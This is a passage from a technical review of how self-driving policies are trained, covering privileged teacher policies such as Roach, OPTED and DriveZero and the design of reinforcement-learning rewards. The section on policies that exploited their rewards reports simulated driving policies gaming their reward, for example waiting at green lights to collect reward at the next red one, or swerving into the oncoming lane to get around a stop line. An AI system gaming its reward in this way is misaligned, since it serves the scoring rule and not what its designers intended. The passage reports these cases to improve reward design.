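The expert in the Mario test was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Driving researchers also use privileged teachers of this kind. Such a teacher might receive the exact positions of all other vehicles, and it can label as many situations as the developer has computing time for.

People are much worse than teacher policies at this labelling. In DAgger, they have to steer while the learner controls the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this is less safe and probably makes the labels worse, because the car seems to respond late to the person's steering. Labelling afterwards is also hard. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, point out that it is easy to record what a driver does, but hard for a person to work out the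 right steering and acceleration from sensor data recorded when they weren't driving.

A teacher policy can also label far more states than a person could. In each training round described in *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026), the student makes 32 drives of 20 seconds, with ten decisions a second. The teacher labels all 6,400 states in 13.5 seconds, and each label is a plan for the next few seconds. A person who needed ten seconds per label would take almost 18 hours.

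### Learning by Cheating and Roach

In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) applied privileged teachers to urban driving in the CARLA simulator. They first trained a teacher to copy CARLA's built-in autopilot. The teacher received a map showing lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, so it had to learn how to drive but not how to recognize these things in camera images. They then trained a student with a single front camera to match the teacher.

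Splitting the training in two did not help by itself. On routes without traffic, in a town and weather that were new to the student, a policy that copied the autopilot directly succeeded 20% of the time, and a student that copied the teacher on the same recorded drives succeeded 16% of the time. When the teacher also labelled the states that the student reached, the student's success rate rose to 64%. When the teacher instead labelled only the recorded states, but for every possible command (turn left, turn right, go straight, follow the lane), the rate was 96%. Doing both gave 100%. The teacher helped most in this experiment by providing actions for situations that no recording contained, such as having to turn right in the middle of a left turn.

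But a teacher that learns by imitation is limited by the expert it copies. On a later version of CARLA, in dense traffic and again in a new town and weather, the autopilot completed 59% of routes, the teacher that copied it 45%, and the student 39%. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their teacher, Roach, by reinforcement learning, without an expert to copy. Training took 10 million simulator steps, or less than a week on a machine with one graphics processor, and Roach drove better than the autopilot.

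Roach also gave its students more information per example by outputting a probability distribution over steering and acceleration. The student learns to match the whole distribution, so it can distinguish situations where only one action is acceptable from those where several are. A camera-only student succeeded on 78% of routes in dense traffic in a new town with new weather.

### What the teacher sees and the student cannot

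A teacher with perfect information can produce labels that the student cannot predict from its own inputs. Suppose the teacher brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The label is to brake, but the student's camera shows only the van and no reason to brake for it. If most vans have nobody behind them, the student will learn to ignore such labels, but if hidden pedestrians are common enough, it may learn to brake for vans.

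*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such gaps by restricting a rule-based CARLA expert to what the student could know. The new expert ignores vehicles and pedestrians outside the student's camera view. It also allows for things the student can see but not measure precisely. It slows down at night and in heavy rain, brakes for nearby hazards even when their exact speeds imply no collision, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

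With the same student network and the same amount of data, this change raised the student's driving score from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about two kilometres. The score is the fraction of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. On routes of about 150 metres, the student's score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9, probably because there is less time for anything to go wrong. The expert's own score barely changed on either set of routes, so better driving by the expert does not explain the student's improvement.

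Nguyen and colleagues also found that the expert had more detailed route information than the student. The expert followed a detailed path, while the student received a single target point and tended to steer straight at it, even through traffic. Changing how the network used that point raised the score on the long routes to 40.7, and supplying the previous and next points as well raised it to 42.1. However, steering at the target had also brought the car back after it left its route, and without this behavior it strayed more often.

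These students learned only from recorded expert drives. Nguyen and colleagues name compounding error as a main reason even their best student scored below the expert. Their expert is a set of hand-written rules adjusted for one simulator.

### OPTED

Training on the student's own drives takes a lot of computation when the student uses cameras, because a simulator has to render every image. Reinforcement learning adds to this, since it needs millions of drives to find good behaviour by trial and error. Da Col and colleagues observe that this trial and error does not need images. In OPTED (September 2026), a teacher learns by reinforcement in a simulator that renders no images, and the student then needs only a few thousand rendered drives with the teacher's labels.

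The teacher receives lane lines and road edges as coordinates, other road users as boxes with speeds, and its own motion. At each step t its reward is

rₜ = laneₜ × ΔRCₜ + w_g × goalₜ − w_c × collisionₜ − w_o × offroadₜ

ΔRC is the increase in the furthest fraction of the route completed so far. It adds up to at most 1 per drive, and driving in circles does not increase it. The lane term is 1 if the car is close to a lane centre and pointing roughly along it, and 0 otherwise, so progress on the wrong part of the road is not rewarded. The goal term is a small bonus for reaching points along the route, and the last two terms penalise every step spent in a collision or off the road. These penalties do not end the drive, so the teacher practises getting out of bad positions, a skill the student will later need from it. The route is the path that a human drove in the recorded scene, so demonstrations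 still determine where the car should go.

The teacher trained for 2 billion steps, or 22 million short drives, in about a day on one consumer graphics card. Adapting it to the scenes in which the students would train took another six hours. Da Col and colleagues then froze it and used it to teach two students that had already learned from demonstrations. LTFv6 is a camera-only relative of the LEAD student, and VaVAM is built on a video-prediction model.

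The students drove in AlpaSim, in 1,669 scenes that the simulator reconstructs from real recordings. Each round of training consists of 32 drives. Unlike DAgger, which keeps all its data, the procedure keeps only the 512 most recent drives, so the training data stays close to what the current student does. Training updates only the part of the network that plans the trajectory. The part that interprets images stays fixed so that the student doesn't adapt to quirks of the rendering.

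The teacher outputs acceleration and steering, but both students output positions. To turn the teacher's controls into positions, OPTED places the teacher in the state the student has reached and lets it drive on in the simulator without images, while other traffic moves as recorded. LTFv6 plans eight positions at half-second intervals, so its targets are the teacher's positions after 0.5 seconds, 1 second and so on up to 4 seconds. If the student has drifted to the edge of its lane, the first target positions are still near the edge and the later ones lead back to the centre.

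For students that plan positions, the loss is the weighted distance

Σₖ αₖ × (|xₖ − xₖ*| + |yₖ − yₖ*|)

where (xₖ, yₖ) is the student's k-th position and (xₖ*, yₖ*) is the teacher's. The weights αₖ are larger for the positions that the car's controller actually uses. For students that output acceleration and steering, no conversion is necessary, and the loss is the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution over actions to the student's. This is the average, over actions drawn from the teacher, of the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread σ, it equals the squared gap between their centres divided by 2σ². Halving the spread makes the same steering error four times as costly, so the student has to be most accurate where the teacher is most certain.

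Like ordinary imitation, the position loss treats errors in the dangerous and harmless directions the same. The improvement therefore has to come from the states in the training data and the teacher's behaviour in them.

### What the students gained

Da Col and colleagues tested the students in 441 other scenes. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or leaves a four-metre corridor around the recorded path. Otherwise the score rises with progress and reaches its maximum at 80% of the route. OPTED raised the average score from 26.5% to 41.8% for LTFv6 and from 3.9% to 37.1% for VaVAM.

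Much of VaVAM's gain did not depend on the teacher. When Da Col and colleagues trained it to copy the human paths in the same rendered scenes, it reached 25.2%, about two thirds of the total improvement, apparently because it had adjusted to the images and the kind of road. The same training lowered LTFv6 to 12.8%. In a stricter comparison, the students drove but were taught paths that merged back into the human's, and LTFv6 reached 32.9% and VaVAM 30.7%. The teacher's labels gave better results for both, although VaVAM's results varied enough between training runs that the labels' 6-point advantage for it is uncertain.

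After training, the share of scenes in which LTFv6 caused a collision rose from 10.2% to 23.4%. Measurement stops at the first failure, and the original policy often left the road before it could hit anything. Da Col and colleagues report that the distance driven per collision stayed about the same. The trained LTFv6 still covered only 0.43 km per infraction (a collision it caused or a departure from the road), and VaVAM covered 0.25 km.

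Some of the remaining problems do not come from the labels. VaVAM does not receive its own speed, so on fast roads it plans paths that are too slow, and the controller turned the implied braking into swerves. Limiting the combined force of braking and cornering raised VaVAM's score from 37.1% to 50.6% with no further training. Converting actions into positions also makes driving worse. The teacher drove 1.75 km per infraction with its own controls but 0.78 km when its plans passed through the conversion and the controller.

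To compare OPTED with direct reinforcement learning, Da Col and colleagues gave the students the same coordinates and boxes as the teacher, because rendering millions of drives for a camera student would have been impractical. OPTED reached 95% of the teacher's score after 6,800 nine-second drives, while reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million, about 900 times as many. At the rate OPTED's eight-processor machine produced camera drives, 6,800 would take about 14 hours and 6.2 million about a year and a half. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a similar difference for students that use images: reinforcement learning needed roughly 3,000 times as many steps as DAgger with a teacher to pass the same driving score.

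The comparison leaves out the teacher's own 22 million drives, which take little compute without images and don't have to be repeated for later students. The student trained with reinforcement learning also finished slightly ahead, with a scene score of 93.9% against 93.0% for OPTED and 3.47 km per infraction against 2.86 km, because it could keep increasing its reward after matching the teacher.

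Students trained with OPTED ended up farther from the human path than students trained to copy it. Over three seconds in the test scenes, LTFv6's average displacement error was 1.67 metres after OPTED and 0.60 metres after copying the human paths. VaVAM's errors were 6.20 and 4.43 metres. Before any training in these scenes, the errors were larger still, at 4.34 metres for LTFv6 and 6.78 metres for VaVAM. The version of LTFv6 with the smallest displacement error had the lowest scene score of all, so the larger errors after OPTED are not evidence of worse driving.

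### Better teachers, weaker students

The highest-scoring teacher was not the best one to learn from. Da Col and colleagues compared their teacher with two others that had a memory of earlier moments. One trained on the progress reward described above, and the other on a sparser reward given only for reaching the goal, which encourages fast driving.

The table also gives a jerk gap, which is the Wasserstein distance between a policy's forward and backward jerk and that of the recorded humans. This is roughly the average amount, in m/s³, by which the policy's jerk values would have to shift to match the human ones. The students here output actions and received every input the teacher received.

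| Teacher | Scene score: teacher → student | Km per infraction: teacher → student | Jerk gap: teacher → student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, sparse reward | 97.4% → 96.6% | 2.66 → 1.75 | 18.5 → 19.2 |
| Memory, progress reward | 97.7% → 96.8% | 3.74 → 2.08 | 13.3 → 14.6 |
| No memory, progress reward (OPTED) | 93.3% → 93.0% | 3.17 → 2.86 | 1.1 → 1.0 |

The second teacher had a higher scene score than OPTED's teacher and drove farther per infraction, but its student committed infractions more often than OPTED's student. The students of the two jerky teachers still had higher scene scores than OPTED's student, and were worse only in infractions per kilometre and jerk. A developer who looked only at scene scores would therefore choose the wrong teacher, and the students' scene scores would not reveal the mistake.

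Da Col and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that a student learns its teacher's style along with its competence. The jerk figures support this directly, since each student's jerk is close to its own teacher's. The second is that OPTED queries the teacher in states the student has reached, and a teacher with memory also needs the history that led to those states. Such a teacher may also base its decisions on history that the student does not have.

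Changing the reward while keeping the memory made only a modest difference to forward and backward jerk. The large drop came with the teacher that had no memory, so jerkiness and memory changed together, and the experiment does not separate their effects on infractions. The students of the jerky teachers may have had more infractions because abrupt driving is harder to copy accurately, because the labels depended on missing history, or both.

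### DriveZero and the use of human trajectories

OPTED's students learned from human driving before they learned from the teacher. DriveZero, built by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi EV, uses no human trajectories as training targets. Its teacher starts from random behaviour and trains for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Real recordings supply the starting scenes, much of the surrounding traffic and the goals. The goals are places the recorded car later reached, but the teacher does not have to copy the car's trajectory to them.

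The student receives images from four cameras. Each recorded moment also includes the exact positions of everything nearby, so the teacher can plan from the positions and the student can learn to produce the same plan from the images. The student proposes 64 trajectories, and only the one closest to the teacher's contributes to the trajectory loss, which leaves the other 63 free to represent different manoeuvres. A separate part of the network learns to predict the components of PDMS for every proposal, and the car follows the proposal with the highest predicted score.

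In a controlled comparison, students trained on human trajectories scored 93.9 on PDMS (here out of 100), and students trained on the teacher's trajectories scored 93.6. The teacher's students scored higher, at 94.4, only when the Xiaomi team also gave the teacher alternative goals in each scene and trained the students on the resulting trajectories. Human recordings don't include these trajectories because nobody drove the alternative routes. This result matches what Chen and colleagues had found seven years earlier with their four commands.

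With a larger image network and extra simulated scenes, DriveZero reached a PDMS of 95.3, above the human drivers' 94.8. The humans scored 100 for both avoiding collisions and staying on the road, compared with DriveZero's 99.2 and 99.4. They lost points almost entirely on progress, where they scored 87.5 and DriveZero scored 92.5. DriveZero's extra progress outweighed its slightly worse safety in the overall score. It had also learned to choose its trajectories by predicting PDMS.

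DriveZero's student never drives during training, so its labels cover only the states that recorded cars reached. Yang and colleagues argue in their survey that a teacher's labels are most useful in the states the student reaches when it drives. Yet on NAVSIM's harder successor benchmark, DriveZero scored 51.5, slightly above the 50.1 of the DAgger student from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. The two systems differ in too many other ways for these scores to show whether labeling the student's own states works better.

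### The reward behind the teacher

A student can learn from a reinforcement-trained teacher without a reward, but someone still has to design one for the teacher. Zhang and colleagues penalized Roach for large changes in steering, to stop it weaving, and added a penalty that grew with speed, to prevent infractions at high speed. OPTED's reward has no term for comfort or traffic lights. Da Col and colleagues chose its progress term, and a teacher without memory, after seeing how the students performed. Judging a teacher by its students is sensible, but it is also a form of the trial-and-error tuning that Knox and colleagues warn about.

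The DriveZero teacher's reward multiplies six scores between 0 and 1, including comfort, time to collision and keeping to the speed limit. A high score on one therefore cannot make up for a low score on another, as it could in a weighted sum. The product adds at most 1 point over a full 22-second drive. Reaching the goal adds 0.5, and a collision subtracts 1 and ends the drive.

The reward still penalizes crashes lightly by the test in the previous section. A car that stays parked in its lane probably earns close to the full point. A perfect drive earns 1.5, and a drive that ends in a collision halfway earns about −0.5. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, driving and parking earn the same on average at a success rate of 75%, or three successful drives per crash. The trained teacher does far better, with a collision score of about 98 or 99 out of 100 in closed-loop tests, but the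 reward gives it little reason to give up progress to avoid the few remaining collisions.

The Xiaomi team also tested adding a red-light term to the teacher's reward. The teacher can see traffic lights, but its original reward does not penalize running red lights. In a smaller training setup, a teacher with this kind of reward ran red lights in 3.88% of the scenes in which the human driver had obeyed them. Adding the term lowered this to 2.03%. It also lowered the teacher's score in all six benchmark tests, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points, because the benchmark does not count red-light violations. The teacher that trained DriveZero's student did not have the red-light term.

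## Reward signals and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also train a driving policy without a teacher to copy. The policy drives, a program scores each drive, and training makes the high-scoring drives more likely. The policy can therefore learn manoeuvres that no human or teacher has demonstrated, but it can also learn undesirable behaviour that scores well.

### One training cycle

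AlpaGym, software from NVIDIA, runs this process for Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's driving policy that has already learned from recorded driving. A cycle has four steps:

1. The policy drives through a scene several times in the AlpaSim simulator. It draws its trajectories from a probability distribution, so the drives differ.
2. AlpaSim works out the consequences of each decision and records how far the car got and whether it hit anything or left the road.
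3. AlpaGym turns each record into a reward.
4. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better drives likelier, and the updated policy starts the next cycle.

Simulation and training run at the same time, so some drives come from a slightly outdated version of the policy. NVIDIA lists the size of this lag among the things to monitor.

NVIDIA suggests starting with a simple reward:

R = progress − 10 × collision − 5 × off-road − 0.01 × distance from the recorded path

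The last term keeps the human demonstration as a weak guide. If progress runs from 0 to 1 and each failure counts once, then, ignoring the distance term, a successful drive earns 1, a parked car earns 0 and a crash halfway earns −9.5. By Knox and colleagues' test, driving is then as good as parking when there are 9.5 successful drives for every crash. This reward is only a starting point, and NVIDIA advises developers to add terms for the failures they see in simulation.

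### Making better drives likelier

In their survey, Yang and colleagues describe the goal as maximising the expected return:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where R(τ) = Σₜ γᵗrₜ

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, τ for a drive, rₜ for the reward at step t, and E for the average over all the drives the policy might produce. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one. Post-training often also subtracts a penalty, such as the KL divergence from a reference policy, to keep the policy from losing what it learned from demonstrations.

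A simulator reports that a car crashed, but usually not how a slightly different steering angle would have changed the reward. Training therefore raises or lowers the probability of each sampled drive according to its advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method, trains a second network, the value network, to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), AlpaGym's default, compares several drives of the same scene instead:

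Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For example, the policy might drive one scene four times under NVIDIA's reward, again ignoring the distance term:

| Drive | Progress | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the route | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Drives safely but slowly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.87 |
| Leaves the road | 0.4 | −4.6 | −0.35 |
| Hits another car | 0.6 | −9.4 | −1.48 |

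The mean is −3.1 and the standard deviation is 4.26. Training makes the first two drives more likely and the other two less likely. It reinforces the slow drive nearly as much as the complete one, because the crash accounts for most of the spread.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of drives can move the policy. For each drive it maximises

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the drive's current probability divided by its probability when the policy produced it, and the clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, training gains nothing by making a good drive more than 20% likelier before it collects new ones.

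Now suppose all four drives complete the route and earn 1. The mean is also 1, so every numerator, and therefore every advantage, is 0. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy learns nothing from the scene. Because most traffic is routine, much of the simulation time for a policy that already drives reasonably well can go to groups like this. The advantages are also 0 if all four drives crash and earn the same low reward, even though the policy has something to learn there.

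Nearly equal rewards cause a different problem, because dividing by their standard deviation magnifies small differences. If the four drives earn 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The last drive may have been only a metre further from the recorded path than the middle two, yet training discourages it about as strongly as it discouraged the crash. Dr. GRPO, a variant that some driving researchers use, avoids this by leaving out the division.

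Yang and colleagues describe several other remedies. SCORP checks how much the rewards in a group vary before using the group. DIAL makes sure that each group contains drives with different intentions, and when every drive in a group fails, ELF-VLA gives the policy a diagnosis of what went wrong. Training needs a source of variety because a policy trained on demonstrations tends to stay close to them, and no reward can reinforce a manoeuvre that the policy never tries.

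### Where rewards come from

Hand-written rules, like those in NVIDIA's example, take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they can be wrong in simple ways. In their review of reward functions, Abouelazm and colleagues point out that many rewards measure progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car can receive them while driving away from its destination.

A developer who uses a benchmark score such as PDMS as the reward doesn't have to write a new formula, but the reward then omits whatever the benchmark omits. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) note that the CARLA benchmark penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while the score of nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives, doesn't penalize it at all. Using nuPlan's score as a reward would therefore give the policy an incentive to run red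 lights.

Developers use learned critics, which are networks that score behaviour, for qualities that are hard to write down. Some critics learn from people's comparisons of trajectories, and Yang and colleagues also cite work that derives feedback from brain activity. IRL-VLA trains its critic on labels based on EPDMS, the newer NAVSIM score. The critic is a lightweight substitute for calculating EPDMS during training, but at best it reproduces that score, including its omissions. Any learned critic also makes mistakes, and training will push the policy towards behaviour that the critic overrates.

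A world model predicts how a scene would develop after a given action, so training can include scores for actions that nobody took in the recording. Yang and colleagues argue that realistic images matter less here than correct predictions of collisions, progress and other drivers' reactions. If the model wrongly predicts that other drivers always brake, cutting in front of them will look safe. A world model does not replace the other sources of reward, because the predicted future still needs a score.

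### Policies that exploited their rewards

Roach, the reinforcement-trained teacher described earlier, gets part of its reward for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. A car waiting at a red light therefore earns that reward at every step with no risk of a collision. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights too. Lights in CARLA are often green only briefly, so the car lost a little reward by waiting and then collected much more when the light turned red again. In many training runs this habit eventually disappeared, but the finished policies still slowed down when approaching green lights, presumably to catch the next red one. Jaeger and colleagues therefore designed a reward with a fixed total, so that waiting earns nothing.

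The reward for Sisask's self-play policy penalised a car for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. In the rest, the light changed after the car had crossed the line but before it had fully entered the junction. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training reward did not penalise it. Sisask proposes an additional penalty for driving through a junction on red.

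Sisask's early policies also took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, because the simulator had no limit on tyre grip. Sisask added one, and a car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide. Grip varies from car to car and the policy cannot observe it, so driving at the limit is risky.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who trained their policy in a simulator called GigaFlow, anticipated a problem with long red lights. Because of discounting, waiting reduces the value of everything beyond the light. Suppose that value is 1, each step lasts 0.3 seconds and γ is 0.99. Waiting 10 seconds then reduces it by 0.28, and waiting a minute reduces it by 0.87. A penalty of 0.5 for running the light would deter a car facing the shorter wait but not the longer one. They therefore capped red lights at 10 seconds during training. This changes the training environment rather than the reward, so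 it relies on the policy also waiting at longer lights. They report that it does so at the much longer lights that occasionally appear in benchmarks.

### CaRL's single source of reward

Jaeger and colleagues argue that rewards with many added terms create loopholes and also make training harder to scale up. In their own reward, the car can gain only by completing its route:

rₜ = RCₜ × (product of the penalty factors) − T

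RCₜ is the percentage of the route completed in step t. Each penalty factor is 1 but drops when the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit. A major infraction ends the drive. T is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. The car can collect at most 100 points, and the reward does not prescribe a lane or speed.

This gives the policy much less guidance than Roach's reward. Jaeger and colleagues trained policies with both rewards and different mini-batch sizes, meaning the number of simulator steps that training averages over before each update. They then tested them on 36 CARLA routes with dangerous situations built in. The driving scores, out of 100, were:

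| Reward | Mini-batches of 256 | Mini-batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With larger mini-batches, the policy trained on Roach's reward stayed still on many routes, collecting reward for its position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the random variation in small mini-batches had helped it escape this behavior, but they did not test this explanation.

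The best scores for the two rewards, 38 and 34, are close. The main advantage of CaRL's reward is that it works with large mini-batches, which allow many simulators to collect experience in parallel. Training on 300 million steps instead of 10 million, with mini-batches of 16,384, raised the score from 31 to 64 and took a week on eight graphics processors. Roach with its original settings scored 22, but the 42-point difference is not due to the reward alone, because CaRL also had 30 times as much experience and other changes, such as a wider field of view. A rule-based planner scored 73, although it was given advance information about which dangerous situations would occur.

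CaRL's reward fails the crash-versus-parked test because, without discounting, a crash halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns none. A crashed car also misses the points for the rest of the route, so it loses 91 points in total if it crashes after 10% of the route but only 6 after 95%. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty T small so that it would not discourage an untrained policy from moving. The final policy still hit other vehicles about 85% less often than Roach, probably because it could usually avoid a crash without giving up much progress.

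Every nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a small bonus to the reward for each moment without a major infraction, so that the car would keep driving safely after finishing. CaRL then scored 90.6 in traffic that reacts to the car, compared with 82.7 for the best earlier learned planner and 92.1 for a rule-based planner.

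CaRL receives privileged information, like the teachers in the previous section, so these results don't reflect the difficulty of interpreting camera images. Jaeger and colleagues set wide comfort limits because they had no human reference values for CARLA's vehicle physics, and they warn that the ride might be uncomfortable in a real car.

### GigaFlow and self-play

In self-play, copies of the policy also control the other road users. GigaFlow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by one network. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the reported rate of less than $5 per million km, a full run costs under $8,000.

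The reward adds up terms for reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, speed, reversing, running red lights and time. GigaFlow randomises the weights for each road user, as Sisask's later version does. Some drivers run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy receives each driver's own weights as inputs but not anyone else's, so it has to be prepared for different kinds of behaviour. In GigaFlow, up to 5% of drivers are also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason.

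Much of this experience is as uninformative as the four equal drives in the GRPO example. GigaFlow uses PPO, and its value network predicts ordinary driving so well that most advantages are close to zero. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discard every step whose advantage is below 1% of a running average of the largest ones. This removes about 80% of the data and raises training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second.

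The finished policy beat the best previous results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax (a simulator built on Waymo's recordings) without training on data from any of them. In GigaFlow's own simulator, it drove more than 3 million km between incidents, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. However, every other road user in that test was a copy of the same policy, with weights that put safety first, so they were more predictable than human drivers.

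*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested how much unfamiliar traffic affects planners trained by self-play. It trained planners for 100 billion steps, some with a simple reward based on goals, collisions and leaving the road, and others with added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. It then measured their at-fault collisions among self-play drivers and among cars controlled by a standard car-following formula. More training did not close the gap in collisions between the two kinds of traffic under either reward. According to the study, GigaFlow's randomised weights address this problem.

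Randomised weights are not sufficient, though. Sisask trained two much smaller policies in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and the one that was better at avoiding collisions scored 29 on a CARLA benchmark where GigaFlow scored 93. Sisask also staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but in 59% the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line from the policy changed which car yielded in only one encounter. The reward penalised collisions but had no term for right of way, so the cars learned to avoid each other without learning which should go first. Sisask would like to add such a term but has not found a general way to determine whether a car has yielded correctly.

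Jaeger and colleagues' best nuPlan policy scored 93.1 in reactive traffic after training on 1 billion steps, while GigaFlow scored 93.8 after 1 trillion. They suggest that GigaFlow may need more experience because it learns many driving styles at once. Training takes a similar amount of compute in total for both, since GigaFlow simulates each step much faster.

### A reward for risk before a collision

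A penalty that applies only when a car crashes gives no warning beforehand. It can also make crashing score better than waiting. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road, and the car loses 0.1 points for each second it waits and 10 points if it crashes. Without discounting, driving into the obstacle scores better than waiting if the expected wait is longer than 100 seconds. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) try to address both problems by penalising risk before a collision.

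The penalty grows as the car gets too close to another road user. For a car following another, the part that depends on the gap ahead is

risk = 1 / (1 + (g/r)⁴)⁴

where g is the gap between the bumpers and r is the clearance that the car should keep. The risk is 1 when the cars touch, 0.78 at half the desired clearance and 0.06 at the full clearance. A similar term covers the gap to the side.

One version of the penalty uses a fixed clearance. Another calculates the clearance from a worst case in which the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² while the policy's car accelerates at 6 m/s² for 0.3 seconds before braking at 4 m/s². If both start at 6 m/s, about 22 km/h, the policy's car needs 9.7 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 2.3, so the desired clearance is 7.4 metres.

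The reward weights its terms by priority, with progress and risk at 1, driving style (speed and lane position) at 0.25, and comfort at 0.0625. The policy gains up to 50 points for reaching the goal. It loses 1 point for each step of a traffic violation, 50 for leaving the road, and 25 to 50 for a collision, depending on speed.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested the risk term at CARLA junctions without traffic lights:

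| Traffic | Reward | Success | Collision | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half density | Without risk term | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| Half density | With risk term | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| Full density | Without risk term | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| Full density | With risk term | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

In the densest traffic, the risk term reduced collisions by 23.9 percentage points but increased departures from the road by 12.8 points. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off. It may also result from a gap in the reward, which falls as the car approaches another vehicle but has only a weak lane-position term to lower it as the car approaches the edge of the road. Even the best policy crashed in almost a fifth of the easier tests, so the results are evidence that the risk term is an improvement, but little evidence of how safe such a policy could become.

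The reward has no penalty for running out of time, so that a car can wait when it needs to. But the style term still subtracts 0.125 points per step when a car is stationary, because the car is missing its desired speed of 4 m/s. After 200 steps this adds up to 25 points, the same as the penalty for the gentlest possible collision. The incentive to crash rather than wait is therefore weaker but still present, unless discounting or the time limit removes it. Almost no drives in the tests ran out of time, so the tests provide little evidence about long waits.

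### Alternatives to a weighted sum

Different ways of combining safety and progress can lead to different decisions. Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist now or wait for a wider stretch of road. Overtaking now earns the full 1 point for progress but carries a 2 in 10,000 chance of a collision. Waiting earns 0.7 points and halves that chance. Under a weighted sum, overtaking scores higher if the designer sets the collision penalty below 0.3/0.0001, or 3,000 points.

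**Safety gates** multiply the other terms by zero after a violation, as PDMS does. In training, a gate removes the reward only for drives that actually crash, so it is not an absolute veto on risky driving. Overtaking now has an expected score of 1 × 0.9998, still well above the 0.7 × 0.9999 for waiting. A gate on the distance to the cyclist could rule it out, but the designer would have to choose the distance. Factors between 0 and 1 also allow trade-offs. If speeding multiplies the reward by 0.8, it still increases the total whenever it adds more than 25% to progress. The designer also has to keep some factors above zero. Jaeger and colleagues do this for comfort, because an untrained policy cannot drive smoothly and would otherwise get no reward.

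**Constraints** let the designer choose an acceptable collision rate instead of a penalty. Training maximises progress while keeping the average number of collisions, C, at or below a limit d. A common method subtracts λ × (C − d) from the return and adjusts the penalty λ after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

The penalty λ rises when the policy crashes more often than the limit allows and falls when it crashes less often. In the example, a limit of 1.5 in 10,000 would push λ towards 3,000. Overtaking and waiting are equally good at that value, and the policy would have to overtake half the time to meet the limit exactly.

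The designer still has to choose the limit, the step size η and whose risk to average together. With one limit for all road users, low risk to drivers can offset high risk to cyclists. If λ rises too quickly, the policy may stop moving before it learns to drive. Rare crashes are also hard to measure. At the limit in the example, 10,000 simulated encounters would produce 1.5 collisions on average, far too few to tell whether the policy meets the limit.

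Rulebooks rank rules in order of priority. The car compares two plans on the highest rule first and looks at a lower one only if they tie. If collision risk ranks above progress, the car waits behind a cyclist even when overtaking would add only a one-in-a-billion risk. The designer therefore has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie, as well as the order of the rules. Some rulebooks leave certain rules unranked, and then someone has to decide what the car does when those rules conflict.

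Rulebooks often put progress last. Abouelazm and colleagues drew on rulebooks for their levels but avoided this ordering because a policy trained that way might never move. They also turned the order into weights, so it is no longer strict. If each term has a range of 1, a full improvement in style and comfort adds 0.3125 points, which outweighs losing 31% of the available progress.

**Vector rewards** keep progress, collisions and other qualities as separate numbers, and someone chooses their weights later. GigaFlow does this by training one policy on many combinations of weights. In the cyclist example, an ideal policy of this kind would overtake if the collision penalty was less than 3,000 times the value of full progress and wait if it was more.

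The designer has to choose the range of weights for training, which limits later choices. Even at Sisask's maximum collision weight, a car that crashes at 10 metres a second loses only the reward for eight waypoints, plus its future rewards, so no setting comes close to a ratio of 3,000.

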